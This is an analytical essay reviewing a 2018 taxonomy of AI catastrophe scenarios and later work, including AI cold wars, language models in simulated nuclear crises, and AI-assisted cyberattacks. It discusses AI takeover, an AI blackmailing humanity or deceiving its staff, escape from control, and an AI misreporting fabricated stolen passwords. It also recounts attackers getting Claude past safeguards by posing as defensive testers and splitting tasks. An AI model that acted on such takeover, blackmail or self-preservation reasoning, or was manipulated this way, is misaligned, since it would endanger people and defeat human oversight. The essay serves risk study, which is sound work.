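The leads are small as well as short. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is about two points in seven weeks. The 90 per cent confidence interval for a single model can be wider than that. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set a record in March 2025, it runs from 142.6 to 147.3. The data support the view that several developers are close together, but they don't show whether the others would keep up if one developer's AI began to improve itself.

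### An armed truce and how it could fail

Turchin and Denkenberger expect that several AIs of similar strength would either share the world or fight until one AI or a small group controlled it. They think the number of rivals would tend to fall to two, because smaller players usually join one of the two largest, as in American and British party politics. They acknowledge China as an exception, since it largely followed its own course during the Cold War.

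The two might then settle into a cold war, in which each keeps a truce but prepares to fight so that the other can't switch it off by force. Fear of mutual destruction would discourage an attack, but each side would still hope to win eventually, and the human Cold War had many near misses. Even a truce that lasts for decades can be unsafe. If, for illustration, the chance of war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

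Such a war might be over before anyone knew it had begun. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because of automated trading. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that two military AIs could become unstable in the same way and attack each other with increasingly powerful cyberweapons over minutes or even milliseconds. Share prices mostly recovered that afternoon, but a war that spread from computers to missiles could not be undone. Designers could build in delays, as stock exchanges do with automatic trading halts.

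Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, give a more careful account of how AI could lead to nuclear war between states. They leave superintelligence aside and distinguish four routes, based on earlier work by a researcher named Johnson:

- **Intentional escalation.** A state believes that AI has given it the advantage in a first strike, and attacks.
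- **Inadvertent escalation.** Leaders act on false information.
- **Catalytic escalation.** A third party provokes a war between two others, for example by hacking one side's nuclear command system.
- **Accidental escalation.** Failures of people and machines together lead to a launch that nobody properly decided on.

A flash-crash war would be closest to the last of these. The catalytic route suggests that a weak AI might gain from starting a fight between two stronger ones, a danger that Turchin and Denkenberger's two-sided cold war leaves out. Maas and colleagues also point out that an AI system can be destabilizing before anyone uses it, because leaders who believe an enemy's AI can find their missiles may feel they have to launch early.

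In Turchin and Denkenberger's most extreme scenario, which draws on Herman Kahn's idea of doomsday weapons, an AI builds a device that will destroy everything, including itself, unless others meet its demands. If a second AI builds one too and their demands conflict, Turchin and Denkenberger say catastrophe is inevitable. They compare this to a game of chicken in which both drivers throw their steering wheels out of the window. But a driver who sees the other do this has a strong reason to keep his own wheel. Two AIs would both commit themselves only if they did so at the same moment or in secret, even though a secret device can't deter anyone.

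### How people would die in such a war

The AIs might kill people without trying to. Their computers would be where people live, and each AI would probably hide and spread itself across many machines, so its opponent couldn't attack it precisely. Weapons could also harm countries that had no part in the conflict. Turchin and Denkenberger add that two military AIs, each programmed to kill the other side's population, would together amount to a single AI whose goal is to kill everyone.

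Nuclear winter shows how far indirect harm could spread. Maas and colleagues cite estimates that 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas would put up enough smoke to cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20 to 40 per cent for five years. As many as two billion people could be at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the climate models, and Maas and colleagues also cite analyses in which humanity survives a nuclear war that kills more than 90 per cent of people. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions. A war between AIs is much less certain to meet Turchin and Denkenberger's stricter definition.

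An AI could also target people because its opponent cares about them. Nuclear strategists call an attack on cities rather than weapons a "counter-value" strike. In the article's example, an AI that is indifferent to humans threatens to release a lethal virus unless a friendly AI gives way.

### When both AIs mean well

Turchin and Denkenberger think people could be in danger even if every AI were friendly. One AI might care only about humans and another about all living things, so the first would seem evil to the second. People would probably be fine under either AI, but might not survive a war between them. Or one AI might protect people's freedom to make their own moral choices, while another wanted to make everyone happy whether they agreed or not. The article compares such conflicts to the wars between Christian countries during the Reformation.

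In the worst version, two AIs that both claim to value human life each threaten to torture people unless the other switches itself off. It is hard to see how an AI that made this threat could still count as friendly. A disagreement over how best to help people is more plausible, but both AIs would then have a strong reason to compromise, because a war would destroy much of what each wanted to protect.

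One possible answer is for the AIs to show each other their source code. In a 2014 paper, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied programs that can read each other before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One kind of program cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, and a program that always defects can't exploit either of them. Two AIs that could do this might agree not to arm, or even combine their goals and merge into one.

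Turchin and Denkenberger reply that source code can be faked. The proof applies only to the code an AI shows its rival, and the AI could be running a different program. Even the real code might reveal little about goals the AI had learned in training, though a superintelligence might be better than people at interpreting them.

The two AIs could avoid part of this problem by building a third one together, from code both had checked and on machines both could inspect, and handing their weapons over to it in stages. Neither would then need to know what the other was really like. But each might still keep a hidden copy or a secret arsenal, and both would have a reason to exaggerate their demands when negotiating the new AI's goals.

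Turchin and Denkenberger go too far when they conclude that all the AIs would have to militarize if they couldn't prove their cooperation to one another. An AI needs only enough confidence to make the risk worthwhile. Suppose it values an armed truce at 50, an honest merger at 90 and being tricked at 0. It should merge if it puts the chance that the other side is honest above 50/90, or about 56 per cent. If it expected to win a war easily, the alternative to merging would be worth more, and it would need stronger evidence of honesty.

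### Blackmail and unbounded utility

A young AI might also blackmail all of humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger claim that even a benevolent AI might threaten extinction to gain control of the world, and that it could calculate that the gamble was worthwhile even if it had to carry out the threat in 99 per cent of cases.

The claim depends on how much the AI values victory. Let extinction be worth 0, the world as it is 1, and the future after the AI's victory *V*. The gamble has an expected value of 0.01*V*, so it beats leaving the world alone only if *V* is more than 100. An AI with unbounded utility could easily value victory that much, because it might count trillions of happy people on other planets. But if its designers had capped *V* at 50, it would refuse the gamble.

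Even without a cap, the calculation omits the chance that, if the AI doesn't gamble, people survive and reach the same wonderful future some other way. If that chance is 2 per cent, holding back is worth at least 0.02*V*, which is more than 0.01*V* however large *V* is. So enormous stakes justify the gamble only if the AI also believes that every other course has less than about a 1 per cent chance of leading to that future. A young AI might well believe this if it expected its creators to delete it or a hostile rival to win.

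The 99 per cent figure also describes blackmail that has failed badly. A threat works when the victim believes it and gives in, but people might not believe that a benevolent AI would kill everyone it was trying to help. Turchin and Denkenberger treat such cases as failures of friendliness.

A friendly AI could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, so that rivals would gain nothing by making them. But if a rival misjudged this policy, or made a threat it couldn't withdraw, people would still die.

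### Lem's two brains

The idea of an arms race between two thinking machines predates most of the literature on AI risk. In the chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger quote a long passage from *The Investigation*, a 1959 detective novel by Stanisław Lem, in which a character predicts where the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union will lead. Once the weapons reach their limit, each side can gain an advantage only through better command decisions. Human brains can't be improved, so each side will build a strategic computer. A machine that sees ten moves ahead always beats one that sees eight or nine, so each side has to keep enlarging its own.

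The machines then gain power over the societies that built them. A strategic computer needs more and more information, and it begins to demand changes. Its first demand is to be made bigger, and it also asks for things such as higher production of a certain kind of steel. If parliament stops to debate the loan for the steel, the other side may take the lead, so parliament loses its say. Eventually the Earth becomes a chessboard on which two mechanical players move people as pawns. In Turchin and Denkenberger's summary of what follows, the character concludes that a nuclear war would be better.

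Adele Milch's English translation of the novel, published in 1974, includes this passage in different words, so Turchin and Denkenberger are wrong to say they are presenting it "for the first time for the English reader".

In Lem's scenario, people hand over control themselves because each delay might help the enemy, so the machines don't need to rebel. This resembles the gradual loss of control that Sotala described. Lem's chess analogy is weaker because a war has hidden information and no fixed rules, so the bigger brain wouldn't always win. Turchin and Denkenberger also note that democracies had not been eager to replace their leaders with a computer.

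### Language models in nuclear war games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, has since put language models in charge of imaginary countries in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each played each of the others six times and itself once. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without knowing the other's choice. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

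The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only one of the three cases of all-out war was deliberate. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's cases by pushing its already extreme choices to the maximum. Eight of the options involved concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns.

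Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game that had one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. One of the two countries also had a risk-tolerant leadership style, which encouraged aggression. Conceding may also look pointless in a game that somebody has to win, especially when no real people die.

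A larger study had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from a few fixed options in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

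The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use at least one in 28 per cent of 16-turn games. That is still far below Payne's figures. An opponent that keeps escalating probably explains part of the remaining difference, since Jensen and colleagues' models faced no such opponent, but the two studies also used different scenarios and mostly different models.

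Jensen and colleagues also found the models inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent for the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in the countries' policies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often.

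In both studies the models acted for states, and none was protecting its own existence, so the results provide little evidence about whether an AI would fight for itself. They are more relevant to Lem's scenario, in which people ask machines for strategic advice. They also suggest that an AI's past behaviour may be a poor basis for trust. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted on the final turn that GPT-5.2 had a record of threatening more than it carried out, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional weapons. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

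## The 2018 classification: stage of development against source of failure

Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 article centres on a table of 26 AI catastrophe scenarios, including a cold war between two AIs. The table sorts the scenarios into rows by how powerful the AI has become and into columns by whose action or failure causes the catastrophe.

Turchin and Denkenberger consider only human extinction and the end of civilization. They leave out other losses of humanity's long-term potential and "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, such as an AI that tortured people forever. They also exclude the distortion of human values, pain inside computer simulations and accidents with self-driving cars.

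Turchin and Denkenberger don't keep to this strictly. Their discussion of evil AIs includes one built to torture people, and several of their well-meaning AIs would change people's values without killing anyone. Unemployment is another exception, though it might still belong in the table as the first step towards something worse. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls this a second-order risk, giving the example of mass unemployment leading to political instability and the breakdown of society.

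### Rows for power, columns for agency

The table has eight rows, in three groups:

- **Narrow AI** includes today's specialized systems and "robotic brains", which combine some language ability with other skills in cars, drones or home robots.
- **Young AI** begins at human level. It then turns against its creators, spends some time "jailed" in their computers, and stays "hidden" after it escapes until it is strong enough to take over.
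- **Mature AI** is either a singleton that controls the Earth or a "galactic" AI that has spread beyond it.

Turchin and Denkenberger started the columns with the writer Phil Torres's distinction between "error" and "terror", meaning accidents and deliberate attempts to kill everyone. They added people who accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as a scientist who hopes a dangerous experiment will bring fame. They put "rational" in quotation marks when describing these people, who ignore how many others are taking similar risks. If 20 companies each took an independent 2 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 33 per cent.

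The full table has ten columns in five groups. Three columns cover human agency, in the form of error, terror and "rational" risk-taking. One covers the AI's own agency, in the form of bugs and errors. Three cover a bad relationship between an AI and people, in which the AI has goals unrelated to human values, misunderstands those values, or faithfully serves malevolent people. One covers interactions among many agents, such as arms races. The last two involve no agency. In one, an AI that only answers questions or carries out tasks does harm without any goal of its own, and in the other, a catastrophe happens because there was no AI to prevent it.

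The reduced version below keeps the three groups of rows and the five groups of columns, with one or two examples in each cell.

| | Human agency | AI's agency | AI and people | Many agents | No agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow AI** | Someone gives a robot army the wrong command | Ransomware pays people to improve it | – | An automated economy pushes people out | AI helps to create a super-addictive drug |
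| **Young AI** | – | – | An AI kills people to take over the world | Robots replace people | Simulations without consciousness replace people |
| **Mature AI** | – | The AI halts | An AI turns everything into paperclips, or into printed smiles | Two AIs wage a cold war | The AI ignores humanity |

Turchin and Denkenberger chose these two axes for practical reasons. An AI's power should increase with time, so the row gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare. The column shows where to act. For example, a government can restrain a company that takes reckless risks, but to stop an arms race it needs rules that bind everyone, because restraining one competitor only helps the others.

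### Three scenarios in the table

Suppose a general orders autonomous robots to secure a border, and the badly worded command makes them attack everyone near the border. The robots can plan and understand some language, but they don't improve themselves, so the scenario belongs in the row for robotic brains. They did what the general told them, so it belongs in the column for human error. Turchin and Denkenberger thought such machines could appear as early as 2024, which left little time to train operators and write software that checks the operators' commands.

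The "smile maximizer" is Yudkowsky's example of an AI with a badly specified goal. Its designers want it to make people happy and tell it to measure happiness by counting smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the universe with tiny printed smiles and probably kills everyone. Only an AI that controls the world could do this, so the scenario belongs in the singleton row, which Turchin and Denkenberger date to 2100. It belongs in the "wrongly aligned" column because the AI misunderstood its well-meaning makers. They would blame safety researchers, or a company that neglected safety research.

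But 2100 is a misleading deadline. If the designers choose smiles as the measure of success while the AI is still weak, someone has to notice the mistake decades before the catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger say in their paper on a colour scale for global risks that the timing of prevention matters more than the timing of the disaster.

The third scenario, in which terrorists use AI to design several lethal viruses, has a clear row, since present-day narrow AI might be enough, but its column is harder to choose. The terrorists intend to kill, so the column could be human terror, where Turchin and Denkenberger list AI in "dangerous biotech". But the AI is also a tool that speeds up work on weapons of mass destruction, which has its own cell in the same row. Someone using the first cell would watch for terrorists, while someone using the second would limit what the tool can do. Both measures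 would help, so someone who looked in only one cell would miss a useful one.

### How a well-meaning AI could go wrong

The smile maximizer is the only entry in the "wrongly aligned" column, but the article describes about a dozen failures of this kind.

One risk is that an AI might take commands literally. Turchin and Denkenberger think almost any short set of commands could go wrong this way, and they suggest this is one reason legal systems need so many rules. An AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible might experiment on patients against their will. Today's language models usually understand what people mean by an ordinary request, so this kind of failure now seems less likely to result from misunderstanding. But a system could understand what its designers meant and still do something else if its training had rewarded that.

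An AI might also give too much weight to tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose it believes there is one chance in a trillion that 10²⁴ people will suffer terribly in the future unless it kills everyone now. The expected number of victims is

10⁻¹² × 10²⁴ = 10¹²,

or more than 100 times the present population, so on a simple count it should kill everyone. If the possible suffering is infinite, any probability above zero is enough. But killing everyone might also have some tiny chance of causing infinite suffering. The AI would then be comparing one infinity with another, which might leave it paralysed or erratic.

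A change in an AI's beliefs can be dangerous even if its goal stays the same. An AI that came to believe in an afterlife might kill people to send them to paradise. It might also be wrong about the "reference class", the set of beings whose interests it should count. An AI that counted only white men could neglect or harm everyone else, while one that counted every civilization that might one day exist could destroy humanity to protect future aliens from us.

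Some designers hope to avoid such mistakes by having an AI work out what people ought to ask for. Yudkowsky's version, "coherent extrapolated volition", has the AI do what people would want if they had more time and intelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger worry that the AI might arrive at the values that most human cultures share, which could include a taste for war and killing. It might also arrive at the values of one group, or at no stable answer. They add that an AI that learned values from the most popular television series of 2016 might build a world like *Game of Thrones*.

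The television example is weak, because people who enjoy watching a massacre rarely want to live through one. Extrapolation is also meant to work out what people would want after reflection, so an AI that copied their oldest or most common impulses would not be extrapolating. The worry that different people's values might never converge is much harder to answer, since many moral disagreements have survived centuries of reflection.

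Other failures would leave people alive. An AI might keep everyone in prison-like conditions to prevent injuries, stimulate their brains to make them happy, or remove their aggression and much of their individuality with it. In a scenario that Turchin and Denkenberger take from a novel by the Strugatsky brothers, an AI does people some incomprehensible good against their will. Many of these outcomes, though terrible, fall outside the article's definition of catastrophe.

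An AI might also replace people with computer simulations that behave like them but have no experiences. Turchin and Denkenberger compare these to "philosophical zombies", beings exactly like people except that they aren't conscious, and rate the risk as low because many philosophers think such beings are impossible. But a philosophical zombie is usually defined as an exact physical copy of a person, which a computer simulation isn't, so someone could think zombies are impossible and still doubt that a simulation would be conscious.

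### Gaps and overlaps

Of the full table's 80 cells, 54 are blank. All six cells that combine narrow AI with human agency contain a scenario, but none of the 18 cells for human agency at later stages does. In the reduced version, 11 of the 15 cells are filled, so how much of the table is empty depends partly on how finely it divides the subject.

Turchin and Denkenberger call their entries "iconic examples", so a blank cell doesn't necessarily mean that nothing could go wrong there. But they don't say which combinations they considered impossible and which they had no example for. The cell for "rational" risk-taking with a jailed AI is blank, for example, though a company could plausibly discover that its AI has been deceiving its staff and keep it running because it earns so much money.

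Some of the article's own scenarios could go in the cells left blank. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss an AI that halts while improving itself, which would be a bug in a young AI. They also mention "sleeping" bugs that the first programmers leave and that appear only at a very late stage, which would be human error in a mature AI. They say the classification helped them identify overlooked risks, but some of their more unusual risks, such as late-stage halting, were already on Turchin's 2015 map.

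Other entries are oddly placed. The cold war between two AIs is in the singleton row, although a singleton is by definition a single decision-maker. Perhaps Turchin and Denkenberger wanted to show how powerful the two AIs would be. In a later draft they use "multipolar singleton" for many AIs that coordinate through negotiation and trade, but two AIs in a cold war wouldn't fit that description either. The replacement of people by simulations without consciousness is under "AI non-existence", even though it requires very advanced technology and probably AI.

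Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that accidents usually have several causes, but argue that most have one main cause and that prevention should concentrate on it. They support this with the 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. They first attribute the accident to human error, because the safety driver wasn't watching the road, but later conclude that the car's software should be better at recognizing pedestrians. Mistakes by the driver and by the programmers would both count as human error in their scheme, so classifying the accident that way doesn't show which to fix first.

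One of their examples, from Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, fits at least three columns. People want to stop population growth and consult an AI that only gives advice. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each activates a gene, and the two genes are dangerous only in combination. The people choose a dangerous goal, the AI is only a tool, and it interprets the goal in a way they didn't intend.

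Chin allows for such cases by describing each risk on seven dimensions, including whether it is intentional, whether it comes from people, AI or both, and whether it involves one agent or several. These allow 192 combinations, compared with 80 cells in the 2018 table, but more dimensions also mean more chances to mislabel a risk. For example, Chin classifies the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved, although a released virus would also infect people who were not.

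No one can be sure that a table includes every danger. Turchin and Denkenberger write that people can map the future by "creating exhaustive taxonomies", but a few paragraphs later they say their list probably leaves out some of the most serious risks. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of harms that AI could do to society, is more careful. It is a decision tree with six types of risk, and the first type is included partly in case the other five miss something.

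### General-purpose models and the forecast dates

The rows are drawn as if broad ability, self-improvement and a fight for survival arrive together. General-purpose models in 2026 have some features of narrow AI and some of young AI. The same model can write software, explain a contract and play a country's leader in a simulated nuclear crisis, so it isn't narrow. But people still decide whether to train its successor, and it hasn't had to win independence to keep running.

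Turchin and Denkenberger's section on narrow AI includes human-level systems that don't improve themselves, and it mentions "prosaic AI", the researcher Paul Christiano's term for advanced AI built from existing technology, mainly neural networks. Their table, however, lists human-level AI as the first stage of young AI, which they define as self-improving. Someone who treats current models as narrow AI may overlook the possibility that the models will deceive people or escape. Treating them as young AI may lead to overestimating their independence.

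The public was already concerned about an AI takeover before AI reached the stage at which Turchin and Denkenberger expected one. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) examined the risk that language models would do something like take over the world and kill everyone.

Separate scales for breadth, self-improvement and freedom from human control would describe these systems better. But even three levels on each scale would produce 27 rows and 270 cells, far too many for an easily usable table.

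"Robotic brains" arrived roughly when Turchin and Denkenberger thought they might, since self-driving taxis and autonomous drones were in use by the mid-2020s. The article's date for young AI, about 2061, comes from the 2017 survey. If Jack Clark is right that an AI able to build its own successor will probably exist by the end of 2028, people have about two years to prepare for the dangers in the young-AI rows, rather than the four decades or so that the article suggested.

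The two forecasts aren't directly comparable. Clark's is one person's view, while the survey combined the answers of many researchers. The survey also asked when AI would outperform people at every task, and an AI might be able to build a successor before then. But earlier dates were already available in 2018. Turchin and Denkenberger noted in their colour-scale paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had recently raised its estimate of the chance of general AI by around 2035.

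### What a long list can prove

Turchin and Denkenberger argue from the length of their list that AI safety can't have one simple solution, and that the "sheer number" of possible failures suggests there are more to come. In the colour-scale paper, they put the number of kinds of global catastrophe at around ten and give this as one reason to think the total danger is high.

The total risk depends heavily on how the scenarios are related. Suppose that there are 50, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

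1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5 per cent.

The next table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions.

| How the 50 scenarios are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 50% |
| They are independent | 39.5% |
| They are ten independent events, each described in five ways | 9.6% |
| They all require a condition that has a 2% chance | At most 2% |
| They are one event described in 50 ways | 1% |

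Many of the article's scenarios overlap. An AI might kill everyone to remove a threat, to stop people from building a rival, or to make the world easier to predict, and it might have several of these motives at once. Most of the young-AI scenarios also depend on an AI first turning against its creators. In the colour-scale paper, Turchin and Denkenberger warn that separate estimates ignore how risks depend on one another, but they don't apply this warning to their argument from numbers.

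Overlap also weakens the argument that there is no single solution. If 50 risks are independent, eliminating one lowers the total only from 39.5 to 38.9 per cent. But if they all require an AI to escape human control, a reliable way to prevent escape would eliminate them all. Turchin and Denkenberger's better argument is that the risks need different remedies, and a few well-chosen examples are enough to show this. Giving a superintelligence good goals wouldn't stop a terrorist with a narrow AI, and catching the terrorist wouldn't prevent an AI that runs the world from halting.

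As for undiscovered risks, the number of known ones is less informative than how often people rediscover them. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that two people independently list 40 and 30 scenarios and have 20 in common. The same method gives an estimated total of

40 × 30 / 20 = 60,

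so their lists, which contain 50 different scenarios between them, would have missed about ten. In this field, though, the lists weren't independent. That makes them look more complete than they are, and the real number of missing scenarios could be much larger.

Even a complete list would leave out how much harm each kind of event might do and how likely each amount of harm is. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes this point about existing lists of catastrophic AI risks. Each category might have its own distribution of losses, and the shapes of these distributions, including how likely the most extreme outcomes are, are unknown.

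### Six colours of danger

Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probability of each risk to future work. They say only that the danger should be greatest from the appearance of the first self-improving AI until one AI or a group of AIs gains global power, and that late-stage halting seems unlikely.

A few months earlier, in the colour-scale paper, Turchin and Denkenberger had suggested a way to compare global dangers without exact probabilities. They matched six colours with six levels of prevention that the researchers Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel had proposed.

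| Colour | Chance of human extinction within 100 years | Level of prevention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | Below 0.00001% | Nothing | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| **Green** | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives and programmes | A large asteroid |
| **Yellow** | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes and public investment | A supervolcano |
| **Orange** | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
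| **Red** | 10–100% | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | Uncontrolled AI |
| **Purple** | Imminent | An economy on an extreme war footing | A crisis about to become a world war |

Most of the intervals are wide because estimates of such risks are very uncertain, and because a small change in probability often makes no difference to what people should do. A government would prepare for an asteroid in much the same way whether the chance of impact was 5 or 25 per cent. But a rise from 9 to 11 per cent would move a danger from orange to red, and change the matching response from a huge research project to rationing. Rationing and population control also seem to have little to do with making AI safe, although strict regulation might help.

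The authors rate AI red, but in a second table in the same paper they put the probability of a catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 to 10 per cent, which would normally be orange. The rating may be deliberate, because they allow a higher colour for worse outcomes and think such an AI could destroy all life on Earth. Still, someone who saw only the colour would probably assume the risk was above 10 per cent.

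In a forum post, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger explain that the probabilities of the most serious risks, such as AI, aren't known. For these risks, the colour represents how much prevention they require. This makes the scale simple to use but partly circular. If experts coloured AI red because they thought it needed drastic measures, a minister can't learn much from the colour about why it needs them.

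The scale also covers other dangers, and Turchin and Denkenberger rate humanity's total risk red. They say that some kind of global catastrophe, which in this paper includes any event that kills at least a billion people, will most likely happen within a century. They put the chance that such an event would lead to extinction at 1 per cent or more. At 1 per cent, even a catastrophe that was sure to happen would add only 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction, which is orange on the scale. The red rating therefore seems to depend mostly on AI.

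### Ranking the outcomes

The 2018 article doesn't rank its catastrophes by how bad they are. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, a draft from about the same time, rank possible futures by how well people would live in them. They look for "global" solutions, which would prevent dangerous AI everywhere, whereas a "local" solution makes only one system safe. Their five outcomes, from worst to best, are:

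1. **"Lone wolf".** At least one person survives, perhaps only as an upload, a copy of a mind that runs on a computer.
2. **"AI survivors".** A group of people survives and may be able to rebuild civilization to some extent.
3. **"No AI".** People avoid an AI catastrophe because a worldwide ban prevents anyone from building the technology.
4. **"Better now".** Civilization continues much as it is, but AI helps to cure diseases, prevent crime and provide material goods.
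5. **"Infinite good".** A benevolent AI achieves the best possible future, which people today can't imagine.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) published a revised version as *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. They kept the ranking but renamed the lowest level "Last man" and added that this survivor might live in a "zoo".

In the draft, Turchin and Denkenberger call the top three outcomes acceptable and the bottom two unacceptable, because these two would involve unimaginable suffering and probably lead to extinction. This distinguishes between disasters that the article groups together. An AI that halted and left a few thousand survivors would count as ending civilization, but the survivors might eventually recover.

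Turchin and Denkenberger consider "No AI" an acceptable outcome, but they conclude that nobody should try to bring it about, since they think the available methods are immoral and wouldn't work. The 2018 table also lists the absence of AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, because people might be unable to control engineered diseases and other dangers without it. A world without AI would therefore stay at the third level only if people found another way to deal with those dangers.

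The ranking also doesn't show how much better one level is than another. Suppose a permanent ban would certainly lead to "No AI", while building a superintelligence would have a 90 per cent chance of "Infinite good" and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Two people who agree on the order of all five levels could still disagree about whether to choose the ban.

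## Early-stage and late-stage risks, and what has happened since

Turchin and Denkenberger thought that researchers had neglected the early-stage and late-stage dangers in their table. Since 2018, a fair amount of evidence has emerged about the early ones, such as malware equipped with AI, but almost none about the late ones, such as an AI that halts after taking over the world.

### Malware that adapts and pays its way

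An ordinary computer virus carries out instructions its author wrote in advance. The paper describes one with enough AI to model its surroundings, adapt to different kinds of hardware and write messages that people trust. For instance, it might read someone's email and send a colleague a file disguised as the new version of an article. It wouldn't need general intelligence or the ability to improve itself.

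Turchin and Denkenberger worry about a virus that can affect almost every computer, or about many viruses that appear at nearly the same time. They don't think an attack on one kind of system would cause extinction. In a wider attack, people could switch off the most vulnerable machines, but power generation, transport and food production increasingly depend on computers, so a long shutdown could cause a famine.

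However, a program this capable might be too large to spread. The strongest language models run on specialized chips in data centres, and a home router couldn't hold one. A virus could query a model over the internet, but the company that runs the model could block its access. This protection will weaken as smaller models improve. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, though someone still has to install the fixes.

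Dubber and Lazar take the danger more seriously in a 2025 paper summarized by MINT Research. They describe military cyber agents that could copy themselves, spread their computation over many captured devices and rebuild themselves after defenders remove a part. They think AI can already help with every stage of an attack, and that the remaining step is to join the stages together. In another study in the same review, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, succeeded in only 16 per cent of its attempts at 50 cyberattack challenges, which suggests that AI was still weak at some of these stages.

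Later that year, a real attack combined many of the stages. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty companies and government agencies. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results in two to ten minutes.

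If human attention was what limited the group, AI that does 80 to 90 per cent of the work would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes made up passwords it said it had stolen or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its claims.

This attack was a poor match for the virus described in the article. People chose the targets, and the attack didn't spread by itself. According to Anthropic's full report, it relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. It also used a general-purpose model on Anthropic's own service, so Anthropic could ban the accounts. Banning accounts would not stop someone who ran a similar model on their own computers.

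The article also describes ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that would keep its earnings in a cryptocurrency. It would use the money to pay some people to install it on more computers and others to give it new abilities. Its budget would grow only if each dollar it spent brought in more than a dollar, a threshold like the one in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

Criminal gangs already reinvest their earnings, so the program would have to reinvest more effectively than they do. A programmer paid to improve it could keep the new version and collect the ransoms himself. Ransomware also needs victims who can pay, so a version that wrecked the economy would destroy its own income. Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform* lists an August 2025 announcement from New York University that language models can carry out complete ransomware attacks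 by themselves. The announcement covers the attack, but not a program buying its own improvements.

### Drones and false alarms

In 2017 a short film called *Slaughterbots*, about small drones that recognize people and kill them with explosives, spread widely online. Turchin and Denkenberger thought such drones were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves, and worried more about an arms race. Drones are cheaper than nuclear weapons and their owners can use them anonymously, so one country might attack another and frame a third. A government could also use them against its own people.

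Drones have since become central to the war between Russia and Ukraine, where they have killed many people without bringing either state close to collapse. Batteries, weather, jamming and nets limit what small drones can do. The war supports the prediction that drones would be cheap and common, but it provides little evidence about swarms that choose their own targets, because people have piloted most of the drones.

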